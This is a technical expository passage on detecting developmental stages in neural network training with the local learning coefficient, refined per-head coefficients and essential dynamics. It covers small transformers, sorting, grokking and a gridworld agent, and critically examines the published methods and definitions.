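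Maxima and minima are the easy cases. If the LLC rises and then falls, the slope of the smooth curve has to pass through zero in between, whatever the tolerance. Between two rises or two falls, the slope may become small for a while without reaching zero, so the analyst has to decide how small is small enough.

A simple curve shows how delicate this case is. Let x = log(t/10,000), and suppose the LLC follows 10x³ + ax. Between steps 3,700 and 27,200, the curve climbs by about 20, with a flatter part around step 10,000. The number a sets the slope at that step:

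- If a = 1, the slope falls to 1 but never reaches zero. The algorithm finds a boundary if the tolerance is above 1 and none if it is lower.
- If a = 0, the slope is zero at exactly one step.
- If a = −1, the curve dips by 0.24 between steps 8,300 and 12,000. The algorithm finds two boundaries, with a short falling stage between them.

Three nearly identical curves can therefore give zero, one or two boundaries. A slope of exactly zero between two rises would be a coincidence, and a slight change to the curve either removes that zero or splits it into two.

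Step 5 requires a local minimum because otherwise every checkpoint on a flat stretch would count as a separate boundary. The analyst chooses the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time variable and the tolerance. The algorithm then runs without further judgment, but different choices can give different stages.

### The stages of the two transformers

The algorithm found four boundaries, and therefore five stages, in the language model. The last column of the table follows from the signs of the LLC changes on either side of each boundary.

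| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | pause between two rises |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | maximum |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | minimum |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | pause between two rises |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of training |

The regression transformer also has five stages:

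| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | pause between two rises |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | maximum |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | pause between two falls |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | minimum |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of training |

The learning coefficient changes in the same direction before and after four of the eight boundaries, those at steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model and steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression transformer. Such boundaries normally depend on the tolerance. The induction circuit is in place by step 17,000, so the method's best-known result depends partly on that tolerance.

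In the regression transformer, the loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000. The LLC adds the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000, in a period when the loss hardly changes. In the language model, the boundaries are harder to see in the loss, and the LLC contributes more.

The stages also differ greatly in how much the LLC changes. Per unit of log t, it rises by about 12 on average in LM4 but by only 1.6 in LM5, so LM5 is close to a long plateau. In LR5 the total rise of 3.56 is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.2 for a single estimate, so its exact size means little. The rise itself is more credible than it would be from comparing two estimates, because the smooth curve draws on many checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues also found the same main stages in repeat runs.

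The tables allow a rough check of the analogy with Bayesian inference. If constant terms do not change, the critical sample size depends only on the ratio of the LLC increase to the loss reduction. Chen and colleagues point out that this ratio must therefore grow from each Bayesian transition to the next. In the language model it rises from 11 for LM1 to 18 for LM2 and 22 for LM4, consistent with the theory, but drops to 5 for LM5, a change that a Bayesian learner would have made before the other three.

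The sample sizes fit even less well. With the values in the table, the free energy formula places all four rising stages at fewer than 100 data points, but the language model processes 100 sequences in its first training step. Some of this mismatch may come from the estimates, because their absolute values depend on the sampler settings. Even so, the formula cannot determine when the boundaries occur in a real training run, and only motivates the search for plateaus.

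### Stages in which the LLC falls

The earlier version of the study distinguishes Type A stages, in which the LLC rises, from Type B stages, in which it falls. LM3, LR3 and LR4 are Type B. Type B stages are a problem for the theory because the usual accounts of stagewise learning describe networks that become more complex. In deep linear networks, for example, training moves past a series of saddle points (critical points that are not minima), and the network learns a more complex approximation of the data after each one. Chen and colleagues observed no training transitions that lowered the estimated LLC.

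Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the posterior can also shift to a region with similar loss and a lower LLC, since this too reduces the free energy. But if region B has a lower LLC than region A and no higher loss, the two main terms of the formula give B the lower free energy at every sample size above 1. The posterior would then concentrate in B rather than A from the start, so no shift would occur.

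A shift is possible only if B has a larger constant term, for example because the prior gives it less weight. Suppose the losses are equal, B's LLC is lower by 5 and its constant is higher by 20. A and B then tie when 5 log n = 20, or n ≈ 55. If B's constant were higher by 40, they would tie at about n = 2,980. In the three stages where the LLC fell, the loss also fell, which would make a tie come even earlier. Hoogland and colleagues mention that lower-order terms may matter, and they describe a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

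A more intuitive explanation comes from how gradient training works, though nobody has worked it out for these networks. SGD can reach only solutions along its path, so a network may have to learn a complicated solution before it can reach a simpler one that performs equally well. Hoogland and colleagues point to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns the general rule, as another case where a network seems to become simpler during training.

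A plausible cause of the falling LLC in LR3 and LR4 is the collapse of many weights in the final normalization layer, which left the network's prediction dependent on only a handful of internal dimensions. Parameters that affect only the other dimensions no longer influence the output, and each one that drops out lowers the LLC by up to 1/2. The two stages together lowered the estimate by 56.4. If the estimates were exact, about 113 of the network's 51,717 parameters would have to become unused. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the decrease, but they did not test this by preventing the collapse. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it peaked during LR4.

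LM3 is harder to explain. Its LLC falls by only 1.57 while the previous-token heads of the induction circuit are forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the decrease may come from interaction between attention heads, but do not identify a mechanism.

With nβ at 21.7, a fall of 1.57 in the estimated learning coefficient means that the gap between the sampled parameters' average loss and the checkpoint's own loss shrank by only 0.07 nats. The checkpoint's loss fell by 0.18 nats during LM3, so the sampled parameters' average loss must have fallen by about 0.25 nats.

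The fall in the estimate during LM3 may not reflect degeneracy, because a nonzero gradient also lowers the estimate. With the language model's settings, a gradient whose length grew from zero to 0.58 would produce the whole decrease. LM3 may still be a real stage, but such a small decrease is weak evidence that the network became simpler.

A one-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison gives another reason for caution. Like the two-layer model, it made its best bigram predictions at step 900, and it began to use token positions at the same time. But its estimated LLC appeared to drop between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's rose. The researchers did not investigate why, but they used a larger step size and stronger localization for the smaller network, which could account for part of the difference. Both networks had a boundary at step 900, so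 their LLC estimates matched in the timing of the change but not in its direction. The drop also came just before a bump in the loss, as it did in LM3.

### Comparison with Hessian statistics

If a simpler measure of the loss landscape, such as curvature, gave the same boundaries, the computation needed to estimate the LLC would be hard to justify. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues used batches of 1,024 samples to calculate two measures of curvature at each checkpoint: the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the most sharply curved directions.

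Curvature and the LLC did not always move together. Both rose early in LR2, but only curvature began to fall at about step 20,000. Both fell in the first part of LR3, but curvature began to rise at about step 120,000, while the LLC kept falling for another 200,000 steps.

In the final version, published in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries. In the earlier version, they describe the same turning points but count only two missed boundaries. The count therefore depends on a judgment about how close a turn in the curvature must be to a boundary to match it. The turn at step 120,000 is near the boundary at 126,000, but the one at 20,000 is far from any boundary in the table.

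The earlier version also cites both turns as evidence for additional, finer stages. The comparison uses the LLC boundaries as the standard, so a turn that appears only in the curvature counts as a failure of the Hessian rather than a boundary the LLC missed. The results show that the two measures carry different information, but not which one divides training more accurately.

Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to the steepest directions, which dominate the trace and the largest eigenvalues. If a hundred gently curved directions became flat, the LLC could fall by 50 while the trace hardly changed. This explanation fits the collapse of weights in LR3 and LR4. Counting the nearly flat directions would give a fairer comparison with the LLC because the count would reflect such a collapse, although it could not distinguish quartic directions from unused ones. The published comparison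 does not include such a count and covers only the regression transformer.

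## Learning-coefficient curves for model parts, sorting, grokking and reinforcement learning

An LLC curve for a whole network gives one number per checkpoint, so a rise in one component can hide a fall in another. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated a separate curve for each of the 16 attention heads of the language model, using the same training run. Other researchers have applied the LLC to networks that sort lists, add numbers or move around a grid, where it is easier to tell what the network has learned. The terms "stage" and "phase" do not have the same meaning in all of these studies.

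### The refined learning coefficient

The LLC depends on which parameters can vary and on the data behind the loss. The refined LLC changes one or both. Weight refinement splits a checkpoint w* into the parameters v* of one component, such as an attention head, and the remaining parameters u*. It holds u* fixed and measures the volume of nearby values of v that keep the loss within ε of its current value. Data refinement leaves the trained network as it is but calculates the loss on a different distribution q′, such as computer code. The general definition allows for both:

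λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], as ε goes to zero.

Here V is the set of parameters that can vary. The formula is another form of the volume law for the ordinary LLC. It gives the number of extra bits needed to specify the component's parameters when the permitted excess loss is halved.

Wang and colleagues estimated it by running SGLD on the chosen component only, with batches drawn from q′. They used four chains of 200 steps, with nβ = 30 and a localization strength of 200. Each checkpoint takes 800 sampling steps per head, or 12,800 for all 16 heads.

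The refined LLCs of the parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has an LLC of 1/2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 when both parameters can vary, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. If only w₁ can vary, the loss becomes (w₁ − 1)², which also has an LLC of 1/2, and the same holds for w₂. The parts total 1, twice the LLC of the whole. Summing the curves for the heads therefore does not give the whole-model curve.

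### How the heads group

Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 1:7 is in the second layer. They sorted the heads into four types by their behavior at the end of training:

| Type | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 |

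A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "keep ... safe". To find out what each head did, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most.

The refined LLC curves start out similar and then diverge. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the types in the table. In the second layer, two clusters separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. With four clusters, the algorithm also paired head 1:5, which matches brackets, with head 1:3, which completes constructions such as "neither ... nor". Heads that had memorized more multigrams had higher final refined LLCs, with an r² of about 0.8 in each layer.

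The match is less certain in the first layer. With three clusters, two of the four clustering algorithms tried grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads. There are only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye.

### When the heads change

On ordinary text, the two induction heads end training with nearly identical refined LLCs. On code, head 1:6 has a clearly higher value, and its curve peaks several thousand steps after head 1:7's. Wang and colleagues checked this timing difference by disabling each head in turn and measuring how much in-context learning remained. The remaining ability developed at different times in the two cases, in agreement with the curves. The whole-model curve has only one boundary for the completed circuit, at step 17,000, so it merges two events.

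The multigram heads also reorganize. Wang and colleagues tracked this using the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data, because such a model can handle only simple multigrams. From around LM3, the refined LLCs on these data fell for the first-layer multigram heads. They rose for the second-layer multigram heads and began to fall only in LM5. The researchers infer that the first-layer heads stopped handling some simple multigrams and began to support the second-layer heads in predicting more complex ones.

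Other measurements support this account. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "transactions", but by the end of training it mainly helped with brackets. When the researchers blocked the influence of the first-layer multigram heads on head 1:5 alone, the model became worse at closing nested brackets, and this effect appeared at about the time they expected.

The reorganization may help explain LM3, the short stage in which the whole-model LLC falls by 1.57. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times with different random seeds. Some runs had no LM3, yet the refined LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after LM2. The same reorganization plausibly takes place in every run but lowers the whole-model LLC only when other components are not gaining too much complexity at the same time. If so, an analyst relying on the whole-model curve would find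 a stage in one run and miss its counterpart in another.

The start and end of LM3 are also uncertain within the original run. When the researchers recalculated the whole-model LLC on other kinds of text, most curves kept their overall shape. But for some texts LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500, and for others the fall in the LLC flattened out. They attribute these changes mainly to a higher nβ, not to the texts.

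Wang and colleagues also extended the comparison with curvature to the language model. The trace of the Hessian marked the changes from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4, but not the one from LM2 to LM3. The agreement is some evidence for those two boundaries because the two methods are unlikely to make the same errors. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, whereas SGLD uses first derivatives at many nearby points.

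The refined LLC also distinguished some attention heads from others in Pythia-70m, a public language model with about 70 million parameters. The difference between estimates on code and on ordinary text singled out the model's only previous-token head. It also separated the induction heads from most of the others, with one exception. This is encouraging evidence that the method can identify heads in a larger model, but it does not test the stage boundaries.

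### Sorting lists

In a sorting task, the LLC falls while performance stays the same. A one-layer, attention-only transformer receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50, followed by a separator, and has to output them in order. With a single attention head, it reaches 100 percent accuracy at around step 100, and its LLC falls later, at around step 1,000.

With two heads, the LLC also begins to fall around step 1,000. At the peak, both heads handle much of the same range of numbers. As the LLC falls, they divide the range into blocks, and each head copies only the numbers in its own blocks. This looks like a simpler solution, because each head handles fewer numbers.

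Changes to the set-up support the link only in part:

- **No layer normalization.** The LLC peaks after 27,000 steps and falls until training ends at step 60,000, while the heads specialize. The model reaches only about 90 percent accuracy.
- **No layer normalization or weight decay.** The LLC peaks shortly before step 400, falls until step 10,000 and then rises slightly. The heads specialize less cleanly.
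- **Noisy training data.** The heads do not divide the numbers, and the LLC does not fall. They do settle into opposite roles after about 2,400 steps, but the LLC curve has no matching change.
- **Four heads.** The LLC drops sharply at around step 5,000, when one head takes on a role opposite to the others. A smaller drop follows at around step 100,000, when another head settles.

Specialization cannot fully explain the fall in the LLC, because the LLC also falls in the one-head model, which has no second head to divide the task with. The size of the fall is also not proportional to the degree of specialization. In the basic two-head model, the attention patterns continue to sharpen long after the LLC has leveled off. A fall in the LLC can therefore indicate a reorganization that accuracy does not reveal, but the internal structure can keep changing while the LLC is flat.

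### Grokking

The usual test case for grokking is modular addition, where a network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder of their sum after division by a prime. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this task in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a general solution with a lower one. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the training loss barely distinguishes them, but the LLC, estimated from the training data alone, tracked the onset of generalization.

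The theory predicts which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when training will reach it. The free energy formula favors the solution with the lower LLC, and this preference stays the same throughout a grokking run because the dataset size is fixed. Cullen and colleagues therefore attribute the delay in reaching that solution to the optimization process.

They also derived exact LLCs for these networks. A typical solution with K hidden units has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, provided K is not too large. Each unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged, so one direction per unit does not add to the LLC. With p = 5 and K = 10, the LLC is 70, compared with 75 if every parameter counted. The formula can be used to test LLC estimates in a nonlinear network, although it does not cover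 every special solution.

Lakkapragada asked whether free energy could predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on 40 percent of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 grokked. He estimated the LLC only before and after the change, so each run has a jump but no curve from which to date a boundary.

His hypothesis came from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier it must cross. He proposed that the logarithm of the time to grok depends linearly on the change in free energy. The fitted line explained little of the variation. It also sloped downward, whereas the printed formula predicts an upward slope, so the result supports the hypothesis only if a sign is wrong. Another problem is that he measured the difference between the start and end states, not the height of the barrier between them, which he leaves to future work.

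A second test used 60 runs of the toy model that Chen and colleagues studied. Here the line sloped upward when Lakkapragada smoothed the loss before looking for transitions, and downward when he used a simpler detector without smoothing. He judged the test inconclusive.

### A gridworld agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each additional step. In their main experiment, γ was 0.98. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60 percent.

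The researchers replaced the loss with regret, which is the best possible expected reward minus the agent's own. They proved a version of the free energy formula for regret, under conditions that hold in this grid. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly at every checkpoint.

The agent typically went through three phases. Elliott and colleagues trained it with 25 random seeds and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase:

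| Phase | Behavior | Mean LLC ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 ± 85.2 |

The LLC rose rapidly as the agent moved from one phase to the next, while the regret fell. The researchers assigned checkpoints to phases by comparing the agent's action probabilities with ideal versions of each behavior, so this finding does not follow from how they defined the phases. A checkpoint belonged to a phase if its distance from the ideal was less than 15 percent of the maximum. The measured time from phase 1 to phase 2 depends somewhat on this threshold. It stayed within 10 percent of its original value for thresholds between 12 and 16 percent, but was 43 percent longer at 8.5 percent.

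Part of the rise in the LLC could come from the estimator. With nβ = 1,000, the estimate is 1,000 times the average reward that the agent loses when the sampler disturbs its parameters. The reward cannot fall below zero, so a poor agent can lose less reward than a good one. An estimate of 329 means that the reward drops by about 0.33 on average, out of a maximum of 1, so the sampled agents perform much worse than the checkpoint.

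Several results suggest that the LLC measures more than regret. A statistical test on 23 runs ruled out a straight-line relation between the two (p ≈ 0.0001), though not a curved one. The LLC also fell gradually within phase 3 in every run, while behavior and regret hardly changed. When the LLC was estimated using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret, the curves often still had a spike or a change of slope between the two phases, but these estimates were much noisier.

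The timing depended strongly on the task. Let α be the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere. The number of training steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2 closely followed

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

which gives about 990 steps for the main experiment. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped phase 2 altogether.

### Two conventions for the same curve

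Elliott and colleagues call a period of roughly constant regret a phase, and the rapid change between two such periods a transition. For transformers, Hoogland and colleagues instead call the period of change a stage and the pause a boundary.

Suppose an LLC curve stays at 30 until step 2,000 and climbs to 130 by step 2,600. It stays there until step 8,000, climbs to 330 by step 9,500 and remains flat until training ends at step 15,000. Regret falls during both climbs and is otherwise constant. The flat stretches at the beginning and end have a change on only one side, so under the transformer convention we can count them as part of the neighboring stages:

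| Steps | LLC | Gridworld convention | Transformer convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | flat | phase 1 | stage 1 |
| 2,000–2,600 | rising | transition | stage 1 |
| 2,600–8,000 | flat | phase 2 | contains the boundary |
| 8,000–9,500 | rising | transition | stage 2 |
| 9,500–15,000 | flat | phase 3 | stage 2 |

One analyst reports three phases, and the other reports two stages. At step 2,300, the network is between phases under the first convention but inside a stage under the second. The transformer convention also requires a single step for the boundary. On a perfectly flat stretch, any step from 2,600 to 8,000 could be the boundary, but in practice small fluctuations in the smoothed curve would determine which one is chosen.

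The two methods can still disagree after relabeling. Suppose the LLC drifts down from 330 to 300 after step 9,500 while the agent's behavior and regret stay the same, much as happened in phase 3 of the gridworld runs. The transformer method would place another boundary at the peak and treat the decline as a third stage, but the gridworld method would find no new phase because it divides training by the agent's behavior.

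## Essential dynamics: principal components of a model's outputs over training

Elliott and colleagues could divide the gridworld runs by behavior because they knew in advance which behaviors to look for. Essential dynamics also starts from a model's behavior but doesn't require that knowledge. Researchers trace the model's outputs through function space over training and look for turns in the path. Hoogland and colleagues used it in the 2024 version of their study to support the boundaries they had already placed with the LLC.

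### From outputs to a curve

The method has five steps:

1. List every checkpoint's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Put the lists side by side in a matrix, with one column per checkpoint, and subtract from each row its average over training.
3. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the three directions in function space along which the checkpoints differ most.
4. Calculate each checkpoint's position along these directions, called its scores, and smooth the scores over training.
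5. Plot the scores in pairs, which gives three flat pictures of one curve in three dimensions.

The first principal component is the direction in which the checkpoints are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and the third is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to both. These components are the leading eigenvectors of the outputs' covariance matrix.

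Suppose a model gives one output for each of 100 fixed inputs, split into groups A and B of 50 each. The correct output is always 1, and the untrained model always gives 0. In the first half of training, the outputs on group A rise steadily from 0 to 1 while those on group B stay at 0. In the second half, the outputs on group B rise in the same way. If a and b are the average outputs on groups A and B, the point (a, b) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1).

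With evenly spaced checkpoints, a and b each have variance 5/48. Their covariance is 3/48, which is positive because b is high only after a has risen. So the principal components are proportional to a + b and a − b. The first measures total progress and rises throughout training. The second measures how far group A is ahead of group B, so it rises until the midpoint and then falls to zero. A plot of one against the other has a right-angled corner at the step where the model switches groups.

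An analyst who did not know about the two groups would still see this corner. They would also be able to identify the groups from the second component, which gives positive weight to every input in A and negative weight to every input in B.

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues recorded one logit from each of 10,000 sequences, so each checkpoint was a point in 10,000-dimensional space. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. For the regression transformer, they used 1,024 sequences and 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, many more than the 190 they used for the LLC. In both cases, the top three components captured about 78 percent of the variance.

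The regression transformer produces 80 numbers for each sequence, and the analysis includes all of them. Only 8 are predictions. The loss does not depend on the other 72, so training does not directly push them toward any particular value. A turn in this model's path could therefore come partly from outputs that are not used in its task.

### Osculating circles and vertices

Smoothing turns a sharp corner into a tight bend, so an analyst needs a rule for which training step marks the bend. Hoogland and colleagues used a rule from the geometry of plane curves.

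At each point where a smooth curve bends, one circle fits it better than any other. This osculating circle has the same direction and curvature as the curve at that point, and its radius is 1 divided by the curvature. As the point moves along the curve, the circle's center follows a path called the evolute.

A vertex is a point where the curvature is stationary, usually because the bend is at its tightest or gentlest. Points near a vertex have almost the same osculating circle. As the curve passes through the vertex, the circle's center stops and turns back, which gives the evolute a sharp point called a cusp. To find vertices, the researchers looked for cusps in the evolute and for clusters of nearly identical circles.

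The curve (t, 1 − t²) is an upside-down parabola with its top at (0, 1), where t = 0. The squared distance from a point on this curve to (0, 1/2) is

t² + (1/2 − t²)² = 1/4 + t⁴.

Near the top, t⁴ is tiny, so the curve stays very close to a circle of radius 1/2 around (0, 1/2). At t = 0.1, for example, the squared distance from the center has changed by only 0.0001. The first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero at t = 0, which is called contact of order 4. An osculating circle at an ordinary point has contact of order 3, so the top of the parabola is a vertex.

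For a center at (0, c), the squared distance contains the extra term (2c − 1)t², which vanishes only if c = 1/2. The 2024 preprint in one place misprints the center as (0, 1), which is the top of the parabola. The parabola's evolute, (−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²), has its cusp at (0, 1/2).

The plotted path itself can also have a cusp, where it stops momentarily and may leave in a new direction. Hoogland and colleagues treat this as a vertex whose circle has shrunk to a point. Their definition requires the first and second derivatives of the path to be zero, but contact of order 4 requires only the first derivative to be zero. The standard example of a cusp, (t², t³), has a nonzero second derivative at t = 0, so it does not meet their definition. The difference has little practical effect because they identified cusps by looking for sharp points in the plots.

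### From vertices to forms

Vertices are common. An ellipse has four, and the path of a random walk can have them too. Hoogland and colleagues therefore looked for what they call a form, rather than interpreting a vertex in a single plot. A form consists of a training step t₀ and a point f* in the space of the three components. At t₀, every plot must have a vertex or a cusp, and the coordinates of f* must give the center of the circle in all three plots. For a cusp, the center is the cusp itself.

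The point f* is a set of output values, one for each output the analyst recorded. It need not match the outputs of any checkpoint, because the path can bend around f* without reaching it.

Taken exactly, this definition is very strict. Let γₖ be the model's score on component k, let qₖ be the corresponding coordinate of f*, and let dₖ = (γₖ − qₖ)². A vertex or cusp in the plot of components 1 and 2 means that the first three derivatives of d₁ + d₂ are zero at t₀. The other two plots impose the same condition on d₁ + d₃ and d₂ + d₃. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves 2d₁, so the derivatives of d₁ must be zero as well. The same argument works for d₂ and d₃. The first two derivatives give, for each component,

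(γₖ − qₖ) γₖ′ = 0 and (γₖ′)² + (γₖ − qₖ) γₖ″ = 0.

The first equation implies that the score either equals the form's coordinate or is momentarily constant. Hoogland and colleagues tested this on the scores with no turning point nearby, which should equal the form's coordinates. The six pairs of values differed by 0 to 10 units, on plots that span hundreds of units. In the language model at step 17,700, for instance, the first score was −31 and the form's coordinate was −21.

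The second equation is harder to satisfy. If a score equals the form's coordinate, the equation reduces to (γₖ′)² = 0, so the score must also be momentarily constant. An exact form can therefore exist only where all three scores stop changing at the same step. Hoogland and colleagues report that the three-dimensional path has no such points, although some of its two-dimensional projections do. Their forms can fit the definition only approximately, and Hoogland and colleagues set no limit on the size of the mismatch.

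The preprint's appendix also gives a looser definition, which requires only that the three-dimensional path have contact of order 4 with a sphere around f*. This is too easy to satisfy, because almost every point on a smooth curve in three dimensions has such a sphere. The sphere's center has three coordinates, and the contact condition gives three equations to solve for them.

This also weakens one of the arguments for the forms. To show that smoothing had not created them, Hoogland and colleagues plotted the squared distance between the unsmoothed outputs and f* over training. The curve had a flat bottom near each plotted form, which they regard as direct evidence. But with a suitable center in place of f*, the curve is briefly flat at almost any step. Only an unusually long flat stretch would suggest that something special happened, and they did not compare the lengths of the flat stretches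 near the forms with those at ordinary steps.

### How a heuristic could produce a form

Hoogland and colleagues also describe a toy model of training in which a form appears even though the total loss never levels off. In this model, a network can quickly learn a heuristic, a simple rule that gives useful but imperfect answers on some inputs. On those inputs, parameter changes move the outputs toward the heuristic much more easily than they correct its mistakes.

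Let f* be the heuristic. Let E be the squared distance between the network's outputs and f* on the inputs that the heuristic covers, and let S be the squared error on all other inputs. For a network trained on squared error, the gradient of the loss is then approximately the gradient of E + S. Training proceeds as follows:

1. E falls quickly as the network learns the heuristic.
2. The network exhausts the heuristic at step t₀. E reaches a minimum and stays nearly constant for a while.
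3. S falls slowly the whole time, because the network is still learning about the other inputs.

Suppose that near t₀ = 10, in some unit of time, E = 3 + (t − 10)⁴ and S = 20 − t. At t = 10 the slope of E is zero, but E + S is still falling at a rate of 1, so the loss curve shows no plateau even though one part of learning has ended. Meanwhile, the network's outputs on the inputs that the heuristic covers curve around f* at a nearly constant distance.

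The toy model makes concrete the idea that part of a network can reach a critical point for part of its data. It does not explain why forms should be common, because the researchers build in the property that defines them by stipulating that the first three derivatives of E are zero at t₀, as in the fourth power above. At an ordinary minimum, such as that of 3 + (t − 10)², the second derivative is not zero and there is no form. The researchers do not say why exhausting a heuristic should produce the flatter kind of minimum. The toy model also assumes squared error, which the regression transformer uses but the language model does not.

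### The forms of the two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in the language model and four in the regression transformer. The range of influence in the table is the period when the path stays at a nearly constant distance from f*.

| Model | Step | Range of influence | Coordinates of f* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | (99, −5, 14) | starts of new words |
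| Language model | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | (−21, 33, 30) | induction patterns |
| Regression transformer | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | not given | none |
| Regression transformer | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | (343, −65, 45) | none |
| Regression transformer | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | (61, 38, 21) | none |
| Regression transformer | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | (−54, 63, 0) | none |

The form at step 2,500 has no published coordinates, so readers cannot check whether its three plots share a center. The researchers did not analyze forms in the last stage of either run, so the lack of later reported forms is not evidence that the path had stopped turning.

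To interpret the language model's forms, they treated f* as a list of 10,000 logits and examined the most extreme values. For the form at step 7,000, the highest logits were mostly at positions where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word, and the lowest were mostly at positions where it continues a word. A network that moves toward this f* will more often predict that the current word is over. Hoogland and colleagues call this heuristic a preference for short words.

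This interpretation may have little to do with step 7,000. The first principal component, which describes the largest change over the whole run, shows a similar pattern. The similarity is unsurprising because the point (99, −5, 14) is about 100 units from the origin, and nearly all of that distance lies along the first component. Any other point far out on the same axis would have much the same extreme logits.

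At step 17,700, the highest logits were often for induction patterns, the repeated token pairs that the induction circuit completes. In one example, a passage about Jupiter's moon Europa repeats part of the name after 56 tokens. Here the analysis did separate the form from the second principal component, so the pattern is not just a by-product of that axis. The timing is also plausible, since the induction circuit was in place by about step 17,000.

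The lowest logits at this form are harder to interpret. They also often belonged to repeated patterns, but the first five listed are all pairs of the Unicode replacement character, which stands for unreadable text. These logits may therefore reflect damaged documents in the training data more than any feature of language.

### From protein motion to neural networks

The name "essential dynamics" comes from molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen developed the method in 1993 to study proteins. A simulated protein has too many coordinates to inspect one by one, and PCA can reduce its motion to a few important directions. Neuroscientists have used the same approach on recordings from large groups of neurons.

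Olsson and colleagues brought this method to transformers in 2022, when they applied PCA to their models' losses on individual tokens. Hoogland and colleagues credit them with first observing the turn that became part of the form at step 7,000. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp point there, but with more checkpoints it looks like a smooth bend. They also found the turn in models with up to 13 billion parameters, almost 4,000 times as many as the small language model has. This suggests the plot can scale to large networks, although nobody has shown that the larger models have forms.

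The 2024 preprint gave equal weight to two new methods for discovering stages, essential dynamics and the LLC. A workshop version from later that year, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, mentions only the LLC in its abstract. The final journal version, published in 2025, also leaves essential dynamics out of its method. In a comment posted with that version, Hoogland and colleagues say they removed the material and developed it in a separate paper, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, but they give no reason for removing it.

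The separate paper also uses principal components, but not osculating circles, vertices or forms. It compares the paths of many models rather than dividing one training run into stages.

### Comparing many training runs

For *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained 24 models on variants of the regression task. All had 2.65 million parameters, the same architecture and the same starting point. They differed only in M, the number of hidden vectors that the training sequences drew on. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model received a new vector for every sequence.

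A model can solve this task in two ways. Ridge regression estimates the hidden vector from the examples alone, so it also works for vectors that never occurred in training. A memorizing predictor, which the researchers call dMMSE, instead takes a weighted average of the M training vectors. The weight of each vector is proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors so far) / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.125.

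A vector with a total squared error of 0.5 therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a total of 1. For any finite M, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution but does worse on new vectors. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows.

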